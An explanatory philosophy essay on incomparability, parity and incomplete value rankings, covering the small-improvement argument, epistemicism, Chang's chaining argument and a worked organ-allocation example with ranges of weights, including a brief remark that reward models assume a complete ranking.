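# Incomparability, parity and incomplete value rankings, in ethics and in AI preference learning

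## What does it mean to say that two options cannot be ranked?

Most work in value theory, economics and decision theory assumes that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A number of philosophers, especially since the 1980s, have rejected that assumption. They think that for some pairs, neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who was torn between escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces and staying at home with his mother, who badly needed him. According to Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), the problem in such cases does not seem to be a lack of knowledge. Neither further study nor expert advice would tell the student whether patriotic duty outweighs duty to a parent.

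We call such a pair a gap, whatever the reason the options cannot be ranked. Some philosophers think the two cannot be compared. Others think they can be compared, but in some further way that ordinary language has no word for. Still others think "better" is too vague a word to order them. Sceptics reply that there are no gaps, only pairs whose order we do not know.

### Three relations and one score

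One option can be better than another, worse, or equally good. Chang's *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, uses the name "Trichotomy Thesis" for the view that these are the only ways two options can compare. Each relation holds in some respect, which Chang calls the "covering value" or "covering consideration". Philosophy may be better than pushpin (a children's game) for gaining understanding but worse as a way to relax. Calling it simply better makes as little sense as calling one stick greater than another without saying whether in length or in mass. Sometimes the respect does not apply to the things being compared. The number four is not tastier than the colour blue, less tasty, or equally tasty, but this does not mean that a ranking by taste is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such pairs "noncomparable" and sets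 them aside, since nobody ever has to choose between them in that respect.

The relation "at least as good as", written ≽, is enough to define the other three. x is better than y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not; they are equally good if both hold; and they form a gap if neither does. Completeness is the assumption that at least one of the two holds for every pair, which rules out gaps. Transitivity is the assumption that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A relation can be transitive without being complete, just as "is an ancestor of" is transitive but leaves cousins unordered. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, treats the transitivity of "better" as part of the meaning of the word. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, find it far from evident that rationality requires completeness in the way that it requires transitivity.

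Scoring options with numbers assumes from the start that every pair can be ranked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes the typical approach in decision analysis, which assumes a function v that gives each option a number, with x ≽ y exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y). Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so assigning v(x) and v(y) ranks x against y even if nobody ever thought about that pair. Equal numbers represent a tie, which is different from a gap in the ranking. The assumption is harmless for lengths, weights and ages, because things that have a length really are longer, shorter or equally long. For goodness it is a substantive commitment, and one that is easy to make without noticing. It comes, for instance, with every reward model in machine learning, because such a model gives each output of an AI system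 one number. Reading the numbers only as places in an order (first, second, third) doesn't avoid the problem. Rabinowicz points out that when there is a gap, even numbers of that kind cannot represent how the two options relate, though something richer, such as a list of numbers for each option, still might.

### Incommensurable values, incomparable options

This literature uses its terms inconsistently, and the oldest of them, "incommensurable", causes most of the confusion. It goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. Aristotle applied the word to values that lack a common unit of the kind money might provide. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping to that sense, in which two values, such as pleasure and fairness, are incommensurable if no scale equates a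 unit of one with some number of units of the other.

Options can be ranked without a unit for measuring the difference between them. One act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units, and a person can rank oatmeal above cereal for breakfast without knowing by how much. Chang uses a separate term, "incomparable," for options rather than values. Two options are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than," describes how two options stand to each other, whereas "not better than" only rules out one way they could.

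Whether every gap is a case of incomparability depends on whether better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations. If they are, the gaps are exactly the incomparable pairs. If there is a fourth, such as the relation Chang calls parity, two options can form a gap and still be comparable. Many writers, including Rabinowicz and Andersson and Herlitz, use "incommensurable" for the gap itself, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s started much of the present debate, used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably.

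James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) used the word more broadly still, to cover two patterns that no one counts as gaps in a ranking. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Two values are discontinuous if enough of the first outranks any amount of the second. Chang illustrates both with limbs and chocolate. If the use of one's limbs trumps chocolate, then no amount of chocolate makes up for losing the use of even a little finger. If the values are merely discontinuous, a very large amount of chocolate would make up for a loss below some threshold, perhaps the use of a big toe, but no amount would make up for a loss above it. Both patterns are rankings, because it is clear in each case which option is better.

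A firm refusal to trade one thing for another is easily mistaken for a sign that the two are incomparable, and Raz and Chang disagree about what the refusal to trade friendship for money shows. Raz argued that believing companionship to be incomparable with money is part of what makes people capable of companionship. Chang objects that people who refuse to sell a friend think the friend is worth more than the money, whereas if the two were incomparable, neither would be worth more. Raz resisted this view because, if companionship were simply more valuable, people who give it up for money would be acting against reason, and he did not think they were. But then something else must explain why people favor the friend, and without that explanation their refusal is poor evidence of incomparability.

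### Two rules for allocating organs

Suppose a transplant authority must choose between two rules for allocating donor organs, and it cares about two things, lives saved and fairness between regions. Rule A scores 10 on lives and 4 on fairness, written (10, 4), and rule B scores (6, 9). If w is the weight on lives and 1 − w is the weight on fairness, the total for A is 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w, and the total for B is 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w.

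With a single weight, we can always rank the options. But suppose that after thinking carefully about how to weigh lives against fairness, we can rule out weights below 0.4 and above 0.7, but no others.

| Weight on lives | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | A |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | A |

The totals cross at a weight of 5/9, or about 0.56. Each weight sets a rate of exchange between lives and fairness. Moving from B to A gains 4 points on lives and loses 5 on fairness, so it raises the total only if a point on lives is worth more than 1.25 points on fairness. At the lowest admissible weight, a point on lives is worth two thirds of a point on fairness, and at the highest it is worth two and a third. Each weighting therefore supplies a common unit for lives and fairness, but there is no single unit that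 the authority must use.

In the set-of-weights model, one option is better than another only if it ranks higher under every admissible weighting, and two options are equally good only if they tie under every one. A and B tie at a single weight, with A ranked higher on one side of it and B on the other. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, the pair is a gap in the ranking.

That A and B each win on one dimension is not enough to make a gap between them. Preventing a massacre does more for human life than a slice of cake does, and the cake does more for the palate, yet nobody hesitates over which matters more. Chang, who discusses the mistake of inferring a gap from such mixed results under the name "bidirectionality", gives a more everyday example. Going to work by train is more relaxing than driving in one respect, because the commuter avoids the motorway traffic, but if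 the trains are thoroughly unreliable, it is less relaxing overall. The same is true of a third organ rule that scores (11, 1), which saves more lives than A but is less fair. A beats it by 6.4 to 5.0 at a weight of 0.4, by 8.2 to 8.0 at 0.7, and at every weight in between. The third rule would need a weight above 0.75 to win, which is not admissible, so A is better. For a gap, each option must win on some dimension, and the admissible weights must also spread widely enough to produce different rankings.

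Economists arrived at models of this form through utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives he prefers. They thought that without the assumption that he can, known as completeness, utility would become a many-dimensional quantity, but they did not work the idea out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. He kept a single function but required only that if x is better than y, x receives the higher number. A higher number need not mean that x is better. For the organ rules, the weight 0.5 provides such a function, since any rule that outscores another under all admissible weights also does so at 0.5. But B also outscores A at 0.5, by 7.5 to 7.0, although B is not better, and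 nobody could tell from the totals alone which leads make a rule better and which do not. Dubra and colleagues make the general objection that one cannot recover the ranking from the function.

Their own solution was to keep a whole set of utility functions. They consider preferences over lotteries, that is, over probability distributions on a range of prizes, and they retain the standard axioms other than completeness. The most important is independence: if p is at least as good as q, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with a third lottery does not change that. Dubra and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the prizes, preferences satisfy independence and a continuity axiom exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

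p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every function in U.

The set of weights is a simple example, with one function for each admissible weight. Different sets can yield the same ranking. In the organ case, the weights 0.4 and 0.7 alone give the same ranking as the full range between them, because the difference between two rules' totals is linear in the weight, so a rule that scores higher at both ends also scores higher at every weight in between. The ranking is also transitive, because if x scores higher than y under every weight, and y scores higher than z under every weight, then x scores higher than z under every weight.

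### What the range of weights stands for

The arithmetic does not settle what makes a weight admissible, and on some readings the range may reflect ignorance rather than gaps. For example, the head of the authority may have one definite weight in mind that an analyst has not yet found out. Cailloux and Destercke describe "robust" methods for this situation. The analyst keeps every model of the person's preferences that fits the answers so far, and counts x as necessarily preferred to y only if x is at least as good as y in all of them. Enough further answers can shrink the range to a single weight. Cailloux and Destercke contrast these methods with ones that treat incomparability as intrinsic to the preferences, so that it can remain even when there is nothing left to find out.

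Ignorance of the facts is a separate matter. If nobody knows how many lives rule A would save, the doubt is about the score of 10, not the weight, and a better forecast would remove it. The example fixes the scores to exclude this kind of doubt. Chang describes an appointments committee that has to compare a metaphysician and a moral philosopher for philosophical talent. The members read all the work, collect opinions from across the country, argue at length, and conclude that neither candidate is more talented. She distinguishes this judgment from "we do not know which is more talented" because it rests on the evidence the committee has gathered.

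The range may instead reflect disagreement. If one member of the authority puts the weight at 0.4 and another at 0.7, the first prefers B and the second prefers A. Each has a complete ranking, so neither faces a gap, though they still have to resolve their disagreement. Dubra and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to groups, with one utility function for each member of a coalition. The incomplete ranking that economists use most is the Pareto ranking, which places one state of society above another only if nobody is worse off in it. There is a gap only if the several weights belong to one person's values or to value itself.

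Even then, there is more than one account of them. Rabinowicz uses whole preference orderings instead of weights. Each ordering in the set is one that a person may permissibly have, and x is better than y when everyone is required to prefer x. He traces the construction to the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1973 read the orderings as different value commitments or respects of comparison. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), uses a similar picture to explain vague words. Each "sharpening" is one way to make "better" precise, and x is definitely better than y when it is better on all of them. His older essay *Is incommensurability vagueness?* attributes much of the vagueness to how several factors weigh against each other, which is what the organ example varies. All three could accept the table of totals but would disagree about what it describes.

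The model can produce a gap where hardly anyone would call the options incomparable. If rule A is altered slightly, from (10, 4) to (9.9, 4.1), the original wins at weights above 0.5 and the altered version wins at weights below it. The two therefore form a gap, although they are almost the same rule. Chang raises this difficulty with a philosopher called Eunice and a near-copy of her who is slightly more proficient technically and slightly less clear. Different weightings of the two skills rank the pair differently, but it is hard to believe that two people so close in merit cannot be compared. This is a good objection to treating conflicting weights as proof of incomparability. The model can still be used to describe gaps, but not to explain them.

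The range of weights is an assumption of the model, not a result. Someone who believes that the right weight on lives is 0.6, even if no one could know it, has a complete ranking in which A is better by 0.4 points. An argument that there really are gaps in the ranking has to start from judgments about the options.

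## Does the small-improvement argument show that some options are neither better, worse nor equal?

Joseph Raz imagined a person who must choose between practising law and playing the clarinet, and who would do well at either. Neither career seems better than the other. The small-improvement argument is the standard reason for denying that they are equally good. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote a version by Chang in which the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars. The better-paid music career is better than the original one, but it seems reasonable to deny that ten dollars makes it better than the legal career. Whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, so the two original careers were not equally good.

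In general form, with A+ for a slightly improved version of A, the argument has three premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

The conclusion is that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, where ≽ means "at least as good as". Suppose that at least one of the two did hold. Then both must hold, since otherwise one option would be better, contrary to premise 1. Premise 2 gives A+ ≽ A, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. Since A+ is not better than B, B ≽ A+ must hold too. A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ then give A ≽ A+, which contradicts premise 2.

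The organ rules fit this pattern. Rule A scores 10 on lives and 4 on fairness, rule B scores 6 and 9, and the admissible weights on lives, w, run from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose an improved rule, A+, scores 10.5 and 4. Its total is 4 + 6.5w, which is 0.5w more than A's, so it beats A at every admissible weight. But it beats B, whose total is 9 − 3w, only at weights above 10/19, or about 0.53. At a weight of 0.4, A+ totals 6.6 and B totals 7.8. Rule A would have to gain more than 3.5 points on lives to beat B at every admissible weight. If the authority were sure of a single weight of 5/9, A and B would tie at 7.33, and A+ would beat both with 7.61. The example illustrates the argument but cannot support it, because it assumes a range of weights from the start. The support has to come from judgments about cases like Raz's.

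### Preferences first, then value

Dorr and colleagues credit the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom of expected utility theory. But de Sousa was probably not the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he attributed to Howard Raiffa. All of these early versions, however, concern preferences, and are meant to show that a rational person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them.

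The version about value came later. J. L. Mackie gave an early statement of it in 1977. Raz quoted that statement with approval when he made the argument influential in the mid-1980s. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong advanced the argument in the same period, and Chang named it the "Small Improvement Argument" in 2002.

The small-improvement argument can be made about preferences or about value. A person might have no settled preference between law and music simply because he has not thought about it enough, and nothing would follow about which career is better. The version about value needs the stronger claim that neither career is in fact better.

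### Which premise could be false?

The premise that A+ is better than A looks the safest. It follows from Strong Pareto, the principle that an option beats a rival overall whenever it does better on some dimension and no less well than the rival on every other. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle against recent counterexamples.

The other two premises rest on a single kind of judgment. Law and music differ in so many ways that calling either one better seems unjustified. Ten dollars hardly changes those differences, so whatever supports the judgment about A and B supports the judgment about A+ and B about as well. The proof does not require a small improvement, but a small one makes it easier to believe that A+ is still not better than B. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines variants with much larger improvements and treats them as seemingly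 more promising. If a large raise also failed to make A better than B, it would be hard to maintain that the original careers were within a few dollars of being equally good.

The proof also relies on transitivity. Someone who is certain of completeness, the claim that every pair of options has a ranking, can accept the same judgments and reject transitivity instead. On this view, the legal career is equally as good as the original music career and as the better-paid one, even though the better-paid music career is better than the original. Raleigh makes an argument of this kind in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, and concludes that small improvements cannot settle the matter unless we have an independent reason to trust transitivity more than completeness.

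We have some reason to trust transitivity. If someone says that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but that the soup is not better than the dessert, it sounds like a contradiction. Dorr and colleagues cite the philosopher Samuel Wheeler's observation that we don't need to know what the adjective means to see this. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred. They argue against gaps by claiming that completeness has the same kind of support.

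Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection to the version about preferences. They argued that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. Carlson (2011) replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. If he is right, the objection affects only how we should word the argument.

Espinoza (2008) raised an earlier and more serious objection in *The small improvement argument*, arguing that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. When we hesitate between law and music, perhaps we may say only that it is indeterminate which is better. The first premise requires the stronger claim that neither is better. The difference matters a lot for the organ rules if, for example, exactly one weight on lives is right but we cannot say which.

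| Weight on lives | A | A+ | B | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 7.25 | 7.50 | Neither A nor B is better |
| 0.54 | 7.24 | 7.51 | 7.38 | Neither A nor B is better; A+ is not better than B |
| 5/9 | 7.33 | 7.61 | 7.33 | A+ is not better than B |
| 0.60 | 7.60 | 7.90 | 7.20 | Neither A nor B is better; A+ is not better than B |

Each row has at least one false premise, and the same holds for any other single weight. But no premise is false in every row, which would explain why each is hard to deny on its own. A critic can therefore reject the argument without saying which premise is false. Broome and others say that no premise can be singled out as false because "better" is vague, while epistemicists say that we don't know which one is false.

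### A ranking that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that a complete ranking exists and that cases are hard only because we don't know it. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, remarks that philosophers often mention this view but rarely defend it. He sets out to defend it, and describes the ignorance as irresolvable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forrester (2022) likewise holds that options may appear unrankable only because of limits on what we can know, and that the missing knowledge may be impossible to get.

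The obvious reply is that Raz's chooser could know everything about both careers and still be torn. More evidence removes ordinary ignorance, but it does not seem to help here. Epistemicists can answer by appealing to a theory of vague words. On this theory, if we pluck hairs from a man's head one at a time, the loss of one particular hair makes him bald, but we cannot find out which one by counting. If "better" is vague in the same way, a person who knows all the facts about law and music may still be unable to know which is better.

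This theory of vagueness does not rule out gaps on its own. Music and law might be unranked across a band of salaries with sharp edges that nobody can find. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argued that options must be comparable if epistemicism about vagueness is true, and Dorr and colleagues note that this argument relied on a principle close to one of their own. The principle is that if one person is creative and another is not, the first is more creative. Imagine a painter just above the hidden line between creative and not creative, and a singer just below it. By this principle the painter is more creative, even though the two are creative in such different ways that we would be tempted to call them unrankable. There are endless possible pairs like this, so the supposed band of gaps would be full of ranked pairs.

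Many people find it incredible that lives and fairness could have an exact exchange rate that no evidence or argument could ever reveal. But a believer in gaps may have to accept sharp lines too. In the set-of-weights model, rule A still fails to beat rule B if A gains 3.5 points on lives, but beats it if A gains 3.51. Someone who says that this line is blurred, or that it exists but can't be located, has to explain why the same isn't true of the line between "better" and "worse".

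Epistemicism has a more specific difficulty explaining how people react to the improvement. Suppose the authority thinks that one weight is right, regards every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 as equally likely, and chooses by expected total. The average weight is 0.55, so A scores 7.30 and B scores 7.35. A+ scores about 7.58, so the authority should choose it. If we were merely ignorant of the right weight, then, a small improvement would often decide a close case. Raz's example was persuasive because the improvement does not seem to decide it. An epistemicist can respond that we have no definite probabilities for the weights. That may be true, but then the incompleteness is in our probabilities instead of our values.

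### "Not as good" and "worse"

Dorr and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, which does not depend on any theory of vagueness. Their principle, Comparability, covers every comparative in ordinary language, including "better", "funnier" and "healthier". It implies that if two things can both be assessed for a quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. It does not cover noncomparable pairs, such as the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two with respect to height. Linguists who study comparatives mostly assume Comparability, but Dorr and colleagues knew of no explicit arguments for it in that literature.

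Their first argument is that gaps, where one thing is neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, would invalidate inferences we ordinarily make. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. If Taylor's is no better than Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is at least as good. If the papers formed a gap, both premises would be true and both conclusions false. Yet these inferences seem just as secure for qualities with many dimensions, where we would expect to find gaps. We don't reason this way about relations in general. For example, we don't conclude that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor is not part of the computer.

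A defender of gaps could try to explain the inferences by what speakers take for granted. If I say that Sue has stopped smoking, I take for granted that she used to smoke. Perhaps anyone who uses the phrase "as good as" takes for granted that the two things can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues test this by putting the phrase in a conditional, since "even if Sue stops smoking" still assumes that she smokes. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate. A teacher may say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−. It would be bizarre to object that the teacher had no right to assume the papers could be ranked. The suggestion would also be a problem for the small-improvement argument, because anyone who stated its premises would take for granted that its conclusion is false.

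This evidence concerns which inferences sound right, and it is not entirely uniform. Dorr and colleagues concede that the inference is less compelling when it starts from "it is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's". Speakers might also be overgeneralising, since most of the pairs they talk about do have a ranking. Dorr and colleagues reply that many generalisations hold in most cases without sounding valid. For example, most food is not pecan pie, but "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" doesn't sound like a good inference.

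### Can ten dollars make a career good?

The second argument of Dorr and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it starts from a principle that seems unrelated to gaps in the ranking. Under this principle, which they call Strong Monotonicity, a good career is better than one that is not good.

Imagine a series of music careers that differ only in salary, each paying ten dollars more than the one before. If Raz's example works at all, it should work anywhere in the series, so for any two neighbouring music careers, some law career should form a gap with both. Suppose that one of the ten-dollar raises turns a career that is not good into one that is, and consider the law career that forms a gap with both. If that law career is good, it is better than the lower-paid music career, and if it is not good, it is worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it does not form a gap with both. So no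 raise in the series can make a career good, and either all of the careers in it are good or none are. Since gaps link other careers to these, the same conclusion may extend to every possible human career.

The defender could escape this by denying that any law career forms a gap with both a good music career and one that is not good. But music is just as hard to weigh against law near the line between good and not good as it is elsewhere. The defender would also need similar exceptions for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", because the argument works equally well for them. Enough of these exceptions would leave little room for gaps.

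The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. For the organ rules, suppose a rule is good if its total is above 6.8 under every admissible weight. B is good, since its lowest total is 6.9, but A is not, since its total falls to 6.4 at the lowest weight. Yet B is not better than A, because A has the higher total at a weight of 0.7. A defender of gaps can still explain why the principle seems true. Under any single weight, a rule above 6.8 outscores a rule below it. However, A is above 6.8 at some weights and below it at others, which looks very much like a borderline case of "good". The explanation therefore brings the defender close to saying that gaps are a kind of vagueness.

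Dorr and colleagues report that Gustafsson rejects Strong Monotonicity for "good" because, given some further assumptions about value, it is incompatible with incomparability. Risberg and Carlson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability. It addresses only those arguments, so the inferences about Taylor's and Kyle's papers still need a separate answer.

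A bolder response is to accept the conclusion that Dorr and colleagues find absurd, as Rabenberg (2024) does in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*. He compares 100 hours of unconsciousness with 100 hours of a complex mixture of intense pain and intense pleasure. He thinks that, if the details are filled in suitably, neither is better for you and they are not equally good, but are on a par in Chang's sense. He thinks this remains true if the last minute of unconsciousness is replaced with a minute of moderate pleasure or moderate pain. He also argues that anything on a par with a good outcome is itself good. So if the version with the pleasant minute is good for you, the mixture is too, and then so is the version with the painful minute, which is hard to believe.

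Rabenberg concludes that no outcome is good for anyone, and he argues similarly that none is bad or neutral. He thinks we would lose nothing important by accepting this, as long as some outcomes can still be better or worse for people than others. A hedonist, for instance, could say that pleasure makes some lives better than others without calling any life good. Most people will be reluctant to accept this conclusion in order to keep gaps in the ranking. But it is consistent with the small-improvement argument, whose premises are about whether some options are better than others, not whether any are good.

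If there are no gaps, we need to explain why so many philosophers have thought they found one. Dorr and colleagues compare the claim that neither of two comedians is funnier and yet they are not equally funny with the claim that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either. We naturally take the claim about the man to mean that he is not definitely either, and they suggest understanding the claim about the comedians in the same way. They also point out that advocates of gaps tend to hedge. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about such comparisons, and Mackie suggested there might be no "objectively right and determinable answer". This hedging is fairly weak evidence, since careful philosophers also hedge true claims.

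Their point about ordinary talk of equality is more persuasive. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would have made one of the CVs better. By a coarse standard, the two original CVs and the improved one are all equal. The extra class counts only by a finer standard, and by that standard one of the original CVs may already have been better than the other. On this diagnosis, the small-improvement argument seems sound because we change standards halfway through. The diagnosis works best for tiny improvements, such as ten dollars. An improvement that is clearly significant by any standard but still does not settle the choice would be harder to explain this way.

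Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", the relation of scoring higher under every admissible weight still leaves A and B unordered. They do not dispute that such relations exist. Logicians sometimes call one theory "at least as strong as" another when it entails the other, and many pairs of theories are unordered in that sense, but Dorr and colleagues do not count this technical usage as a genuine comparative. Comparability means only that one of the three relations holds, possibly with no definite answer as to which, so the transplant authority could accept it and still not know which rule to adopt.

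### Two people and a coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) also give an argument against gaps that does not rely on language. They start with a banker's life that supposedly forms a gap with both an artist's life and a slightly improved version of the artist's life. They then describe two lotteries in which a coin toss decides the lives of two people. In the first, heads makes one person an artist and the other a banker, and tails reverses their roles. In the second, heads gives both people the improved artist's life, and tails makes both bankers.

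The second lottery is better for each person, because it replaces a half chance of the ordinary artist's life with a half chance of the improved one and keeps the same half chance of being a banker. If it is better for both people, it seems to be better overall. But the first lottery always produces one artist and one banker, while the second produces either two improved artists or two bankers. If the lives form a gap, neither outcome of the second lottery seems better than either outcome of the first, which suggests that the second lottery cannot be better. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this last step Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

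So a believer in gaps has to give up one of two attractive principles. One is that a lottery that is better for each person is always better overall. Some egalitarians reject this because they care about how equal people's lives turn out to be, not only about how equal their chances are. The other is Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues think is more natural for a believer in gaps to reject, especially one who understands gaps as indeterminacy between several complete rankings.

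The set-of-weights model supports that choice. The second lottery has the higher expected total under every weight, because it replaces an artist's life with a better one at the same probability. It is therefore better, even though none of its results beats a result of the other lottery under every weight. On this model, Negative Dominance is false, and the coin example is no reason to give up gaps. However, some prominent defenders of gaps could not follow this route, because their views about choice require Negative Dominance.

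If the premises of the small-improvement argument are true, there are pairs of options in which neither is better and the two are not equally good. Concluding that such options are incomparable requires a further premise, the Trichotomy Thesis, which the argument does not support. Chang (1997) rejects that thesis in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*. She argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than philosophers have usually supposed.

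## Are such options on a par or beyond comparison?

Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang agree that there are gaps in the ranking but disagree about what they are. Raz thought that options such as law and the clarinet are incomparable. He counted two options as incomparable if neither is better and some further option is, or could be, better than one of them but not the other, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Chang thinks that two options can pass this test and still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par".

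Raz thought that a choice between incomparable options can be rational. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, explains that in Raz's view we can use reason to determine which options are "rationally eligible". If several incomparable options are eligible, the choice between them depends on the person's will. This is unlike a choice between equally good options, where it doesn't matter which one we take. Raz wrote in 1986 that incomparability marks "the inability of reason to guide our action, not the insignificance of our choice". Someone who gives up music for law may lose a great deal, even though the reasons for law were no weaker than the reasons for music.

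If "incomparable" meant "neither better, worse nor equally good", Chang's view would contradict itself. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with an imaginary dispute. Suppose someone thinks that two things are comparable only if one of them is better, and concludes that equally good things cannot be compared. We would say that she had overlooked a relation, not that she meant something different by "comparable". So our idea of comparability does not seem to depend on a fixed list of relations, and we can sensibly ask whether the usual list of three is also too short. Chang still needs a reason to think that some pair standing in none of those three relations is comparable.

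### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang's main argument compares artists for creativity. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo form a gap, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Now imagine a sculptor who is just like Michelangelo except that he is slightly worse in one respect, then another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to a very bad sculptor, whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. The "chaining argument" climbs back up from there. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out its premises roughly as follows:

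1. Mozart and Michelangelo form a gap.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
3. A series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each differing from the next by a small amount in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the sculptors next to him.

Applying premise 4 repeatedly takes us from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. By premise 1, none of the usual three relations holds between them, so there must be a fourth.

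The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would need only one step, because Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi. But someone who believes in incomparability would reject that assumption, since two excellent artists could both be better than a bad one without being comparable with each other.

Chang calls premise 4 the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that changing one of two very different careers slightly, in a single respect, could make them incomparable if they were comparable before. She also thinks of comparable things as having some difference in value, even if that difference is zero. It would be strange if a tiny change left no difference at all, not even a zero one.

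Chang restricts the principle to comparisons that involve weighing one consideration against another. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, and we call one state of affairs better only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If (10, 9) and (9, 10) represent two people's well-being in two states, those states are incomparable. But raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 makes it (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one dimension turns incomparability into comparability. Chang accepts this, and so allows for some real incomparability.

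A series of small changes can also introduce a new value. Chang imagines gradually raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the career may start to offer membership of the upper class, which was not part of the original comparison. In some cases we can avoid this by including a small amount of the new value from the start. We can also improve one career and worsen the other, so that neither has to change as much. The argument needs only one pair of options for which the problem doesn't arise.

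### Where the chain could break

We can build a similar chain for the organ rules. Start with a rule that scores 1 on lives and 4 on fairness, and raise its score on lives by 0.01 at a time. Rule B, which scores 6 on lives and 9 on fairness, beats this rule at every admissible weight as long as the rule's score on lives is 8.14 or lower. At 8.15, the rule overtakes B by 6.905 to 6.9 when the weight on lives is 0.7, so the two now form a gap. They still form one when the score on lives reaches 10, which gives us rule A.

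If gaps are cases of incomparability, then comparability with B ended between 8.14 and 8.15. Chang's principle implies that it could not have ended there, so A must still be comparable with B. The totals are consistent with both descriptions.

Boot argues that something important changes along such a chain, even though every step is small. A career with a very low salary and an average workplace is worse in both respects than one with an average salary and a very pleasant workplace. We can see this without weighing salary against workplace. Once the first career's salary overtakes the second's, we have to weigh the two, and Raz and Chang disagree about whether we can. Boot suspects that the Talentlessi example has the same defect, since Talentlessi seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect.

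Chang can start the chain further up, with a career that pays slightly more but has a much worse workplace. Boot replies that if the extra pay is only a few cents, we ignore it instead of weighing it. If the extra pay is significant, choosing the better-paid career may not be irrational, and the two careers might already be incomparable. Even if that choice is irrational at first, somewhere along the chain either career becomes a reasonable choice. Several philosophers, including Raz, treat that as a sign of incomparability, so they have no reason to grant that the careers remain comparable.

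Chang could use the organ rules to give a partial answer. A rule that scores 8 on lives and 4 on fairness saves non-trivially more lives than B, but B is better at every admissible weight. Anyone who agrees that B is better has already weighed lives against fairness. It would be odd to say that the two cannot be weighed at all once the score on lives reaches 8.15. But a believer in incomparability can make the more modest claim that we can weigh them, and that one rule comes out better only when the differences are lopsided enough.

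The other main objection is that the chaining argument resembles a well-known fallacy. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound cannot make a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Sorites arguments like this one exploit the vagueness of words like "rich". Chang points out that not every argument of this form is a fallacy. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number we reach this way is a natural number. She also suggests, tentatively, that "comparable" may not be vague, because things are either comparable or not. Her main reply is that gaps are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

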